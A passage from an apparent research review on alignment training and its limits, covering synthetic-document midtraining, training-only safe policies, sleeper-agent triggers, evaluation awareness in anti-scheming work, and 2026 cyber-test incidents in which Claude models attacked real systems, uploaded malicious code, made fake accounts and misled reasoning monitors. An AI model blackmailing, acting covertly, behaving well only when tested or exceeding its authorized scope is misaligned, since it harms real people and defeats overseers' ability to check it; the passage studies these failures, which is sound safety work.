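Kutasov and colleagues used the same approach with Claude's constitution. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on general chat examples. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't resemble the blackmail test, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

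The model recalled the constitution less accurately when the researchers trained it on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers. They suggest that a model learns facts from text in pretraining and mostly learns from chats how to use them.

The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, though recalling it isn't the same as acting on it. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They had learned about a character called Claude without fully adopting its views.

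### OpenAI's negative result

The stories OpenAI tested came from *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The model trained with documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary web text. On questions from a textbook, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

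The benefit persisted after fine-tuning on chats and on human-style preferences. When the fine-tuned models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. The models were too weak for agentic tests and were not trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment in March 2026 with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, the second was trained on the same number of tokens about misaligned AIs, and the third skipped this stage. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

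On the two-option questions, the versions came out in the expected order, with smaller differences than Tice and colleagues had found. Further from the documents, the pattern broke down:

- On five of seven chat evaluations, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned AIs scored about the same. The aligned version did better on a blackmail test, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
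- Both versions scored at least as well as the one without documents on every chat evaluation.
- On agentic evaluations, the three averages did not differ significantly. The aligned version was the best at avoiding collusion between agents and falsified logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking long documents.

The second result is odd if models simply imitate the AIs they read about. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, so it later learns good behavior more easily.

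### Why the results differ

| Work | Documents | Training afterward | Result on agentic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a spec and the reasons for it | conversations that follow the spec | 68% to 5%, and 54% to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | the constitution, and stories about good AIs | general chats | blackmail from 65% to 19% |
| OpenAI | stories and articles about AIs making choices | reasoning problems, no safety training | no consistent difference |

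The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues. The content may matter more, because OpenAI's documents describe what various fictional AIs did, while Li and colleagues' documents explain principles the model itself should follow. But stories about other AIs can also work, since Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment with just 14 million tokens of them.

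A more likely reason is the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues' conversations gave the model practice in applying the spec. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its later training used problems where the documents were irrelevant. Even ordinary fine-tuning may erase the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

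Reinforcement learning may also weaken the documents' effect on behavior. Baines and colleagues tested this with a Gemma model in the dispatch world, using assignments on which the two rules agreed. The Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned first, it often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

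In the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, the documents' benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. The safest reading is that documents help when later training reinforces the same behavior, and that little of their effect may remain after training on unrelated problems.

Details of the data can also decide the outcome. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts on Gemini 3 Flash, many of which damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers eventually improved results on most of their safety tests, though not all. Their early models could list the desired traits but did not yet show them reliably in conversation. A single success or failure with one set of documents is therefore weak evidence about the whole method.

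### Pretraining order and the spread of refusals

What a model learned before fine-tuning can also determine whether a refusal trained on one task spreads to others. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught tiny two-layer transformers two tasks. The model sees four strings of letters, each followed by its first letter in one task and its last letter in the other, and has to continue the pattern for a fifth string.

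In *balanced* pretraining, half of the examples came from each task throughout. In *imbalanced* pretraining, 90% of the examples came from one task at first, and the shares gradually became equal. All 100 models with imbalanced pretraining learned to do both tasks on new strings, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced pretraining did. Most of the others apparently memorized their training examples.

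The researchers then took the models that had learned both tasks and fine-tuned them to refuse one. A tenth of the fine-tuning examples showed the other task done normally. Models with balanced pretraining often refused the task they were supposed to keep doing, especially early in fine-tuning, while models with imbalanced pretraining rarely did. The balanced models had been just as capable of telling the tasks apart.

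The difference came from how the networks had organized the tasks. Disabling attention in the second layer of a balanced model cut accuracy to 52% on copying the first letter and 43% on copying the last. In an imbalanced model, it cut accuracy to 2% on the first letter and left it at 99% on the last. The balanced model ran both tasks through one pathway, so a refusal trained on one also affected the other.

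A second experiment used short artificial profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Pretraining either kept the share of rule-breaking profiles at 40% or raised it from 5% to 80%, and fine-tuning then used only profiles that followed the rules. Both kinds of model almost stopped breaking the rules in profiles they wrote freely. But when a prompt was designed to trigger a particular rule, the models pretrained with a constant 40% share broke it more often than the others.

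Nobody knows whether order has the same effect in large language models, which learn a vast number of overlapping tasks. If it does, separate pathways would help keep a learned refusal from spreading to harmless requests. A shared pathway might be better when a refusal learned in chat should also apply to tool use.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

The main hope for documents is that they could teach behavior that developers can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on assignments that demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven deciding clauses. The documents covered all seven. On the two clauses not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 26% and 37%. On the five demonstrated clauses, models complied fully with or without the documents.

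Some of that gain came from worked examples of the two clauses in the documents. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

Fine-tuning can even weaken what the documents taught. In another experiment, the documents described "Python 4", an invented programming language, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules but not four others. After 1,024 examples, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest. The models may have learned from the examples that Python 4 code has the four demonstrated features and otherwise looks like ordinary Python.

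To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, Google DeepMind researchers wrote examples in which asking was always reasonable. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples needed to include clear questions as well as unclear ones, just as refusal training needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Explaining a rule can therefore replace much of the variety among its examples when those examples fit the intended rule but also fit others. Explanation is a weak substitute for demonstrating each rule, and it doesn't protect a rule from later examples that contradict it.

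## Models that can tell one kind of task from another

Every method described so far works only if what a model learns in training also governs its behavior elsewhere. If a model can recognize the training tasks as a class, it can learn to behave well on those tasks and differently on others. Adding more training tasks would not correct this, because the model would behave well on those too. Barzdukas and colleagues built small language models that show how this could happen.

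They start from the idealized mixture described earlier, in which RL changes only the shares of fixed policies:

π_w(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives that response, and wᵢ is the policy's share of the mixture. A single policy can behave differently on different kinds of task.

The paper proves that, over long training, the share of any policy that earns less than the highest reward on the training tasks shrinks toward zero. It also proves that, among policies that tie for the highest reward, the more common ones keep becoming more common relative to the rest. Neither result depends on what the policies do outside training.

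The second result means training can make a model less safe in deployment. Suppose a mixture contains the three policies below, with made-up starting shares, and safe behavior earns a reward of 1 in training. The paper's equations then give the mixture when the unsafe policy has shrunk to 1%.

| Policy | Share before RL | Share after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | 10% | 4% |
| Safe only on training tasks | 30% | 95% |
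| Unsafe everywhere | 60% | 1% |

Safe behavior rises from 40% to 99% on the training tasks but falls from 10% to 4% on other tasks. With enough RL, examples that distinguish between otherwise tied policies would favor the one that is safe everywhere.

### Alice and Bob

To try this on a real network, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". In half of the example answers, the assistant called itself Alice, answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. In the other half, it called itself Bob and did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

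The researchers then applied RL to 480 questions under label A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma's 0.65, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. RL had made it respond as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses under label B. Training on label B instead made the model respond as Bob and had the opposite effect.

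The result also held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In one version without artificial labels, the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and science, and RL on either kind again reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

### More task types and later years

A larger version used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels. Each policy answered questions under its three labels and refused the rest. When the researchers applied RL on questions under labels A, D and F, the model settled on the policy that answers only those questions. Accuracy reached about 60% on them and fell to zero on questions under B, C and E.

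Training on half of the task types therefore taught the model nothing useful about the other half. But RL had no general policy to select, because no policy in the mixture answered every type of question. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if one did.

Another version tests *online training*, in which developers keep updating a model on recent tasks from real use. The labels were years, and the three policies were to answer questions up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The 2024 cutoff made up 80% of the fine-tuning examples, the 2025 cutoff 15% and the 2026 cutoff 5%.

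After RL on questions labeled 2025, the model used the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time. After further RL on 2026 questions, it used the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Each update corrected the model's behavior on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The first update also fits the second part of the proof. The 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both earn full reward on 2025 questions, and the model learned the one it used more often before training.

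The researchers built all these models to fail in this way. The experiments show that a model can get good results in training and still behave badly elsewhere, and that more training can widen the gap. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary models. Barzdukas and colleagues also found it hard to make the setup realistic in several respects at once.

### Triggers that survive safety training

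In the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular cue, such as a certain year. The models still misbehaved on that cue after safety training on prompts without it.

In the Alice and Bob experiment, RL on one side of a cue could damage behavior on the other, and either side could be the one damaged. Triggers can also arise unintentionally. For example, models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations misbehaved only when prompts resembled code.

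### Training against covert actions

Safety researchers worry most about cues that a situation is a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its test scores overstate how well it behaves in use.

This complicates the results of a large 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues tried to reduce *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They measured *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against such actions and trained the models to reason about those principles before acting.

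The tests were varied and deliberately unlike the training, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments. After training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them.

For example, suppose a model acts covertly 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If training raises the share of tests it suspects from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of covert action falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, even though the model behaves the same as before in each condition. In real use, where it doesn't suspect a test, the rate is still 10%. The true improvement in o3 is somewhere between zero and the full measured drop, but we can't tell where from the headline figures.

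### Cyber tests that reached real systems

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth:

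- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognized the mistake and stopped, but in most replays it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

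Only two of the three models described their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its authorization, and it attacked much less often in replays where Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. One reason was a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence from its incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the evidence a likely sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, or about 1%.

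The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

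### Telling the model that the target is real

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it was mistaken about its surroundings, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation without internet access. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and edited the summary to state or suggest, in up to 16 ways, that the software project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

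The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. When asked directly, Mythos 5 with about four edits said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But with all 16 edits, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. With an added section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's replays of its Mythos 5 incident gave a partly similar result. Signs that the environment was real, shown just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

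One unambiguous line did change its behavior. When the latest output stated that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic's line was the latest thing the model had read, while Järviniemi and colleagues had put their edits in a summary of earlier work. That may partly explain the difference, because Anthropic found that timing mattered for another kind of message, a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

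| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The model could follow the rule, but it did so less reliably after only a few turns of continuing its own work. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also biased how the model interpreted new evidence.

### Which setting the rule depends on

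One possibility is that Mythos 5 had learned "don't attack real people" but wrongly thought it was in a simulation. This fits the effect of the unambiguous line, but not the runs in which the model attacked even though it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The rule would then depend on the task as well as on the setting the model infers. This resembles the gap between chat and agentic tasks, and it would explain why correcting the facts changed the model's answers more than its conduct. The researchers didn't have the training details needed to test the idea.

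They also propose that training may have favored models that reason toward whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation in 12% of its answers, although it was released that year. It gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

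The evidence for this cause is indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its RL transcripts, but such reasoning did not become more common during training, and Anthropic did not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This gives some support to broader safety training, though the added environments may also have increased the total amount of safety training.

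The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. In the replicated incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Claude models.

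### Whether newer models are safer

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the main reason models gave when they didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
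| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it expected or met obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it. The rate for Opus 4.8 could also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

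The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterward. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic's own replication was less reassuring. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

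Bad behavior in a simulation is hard to interpret when the model says the environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. But discounting those runs would be risky, because a model can say the same about a real system. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says the environment is fake.

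A model's mistaken reasoning about its setting can also mislead its monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.
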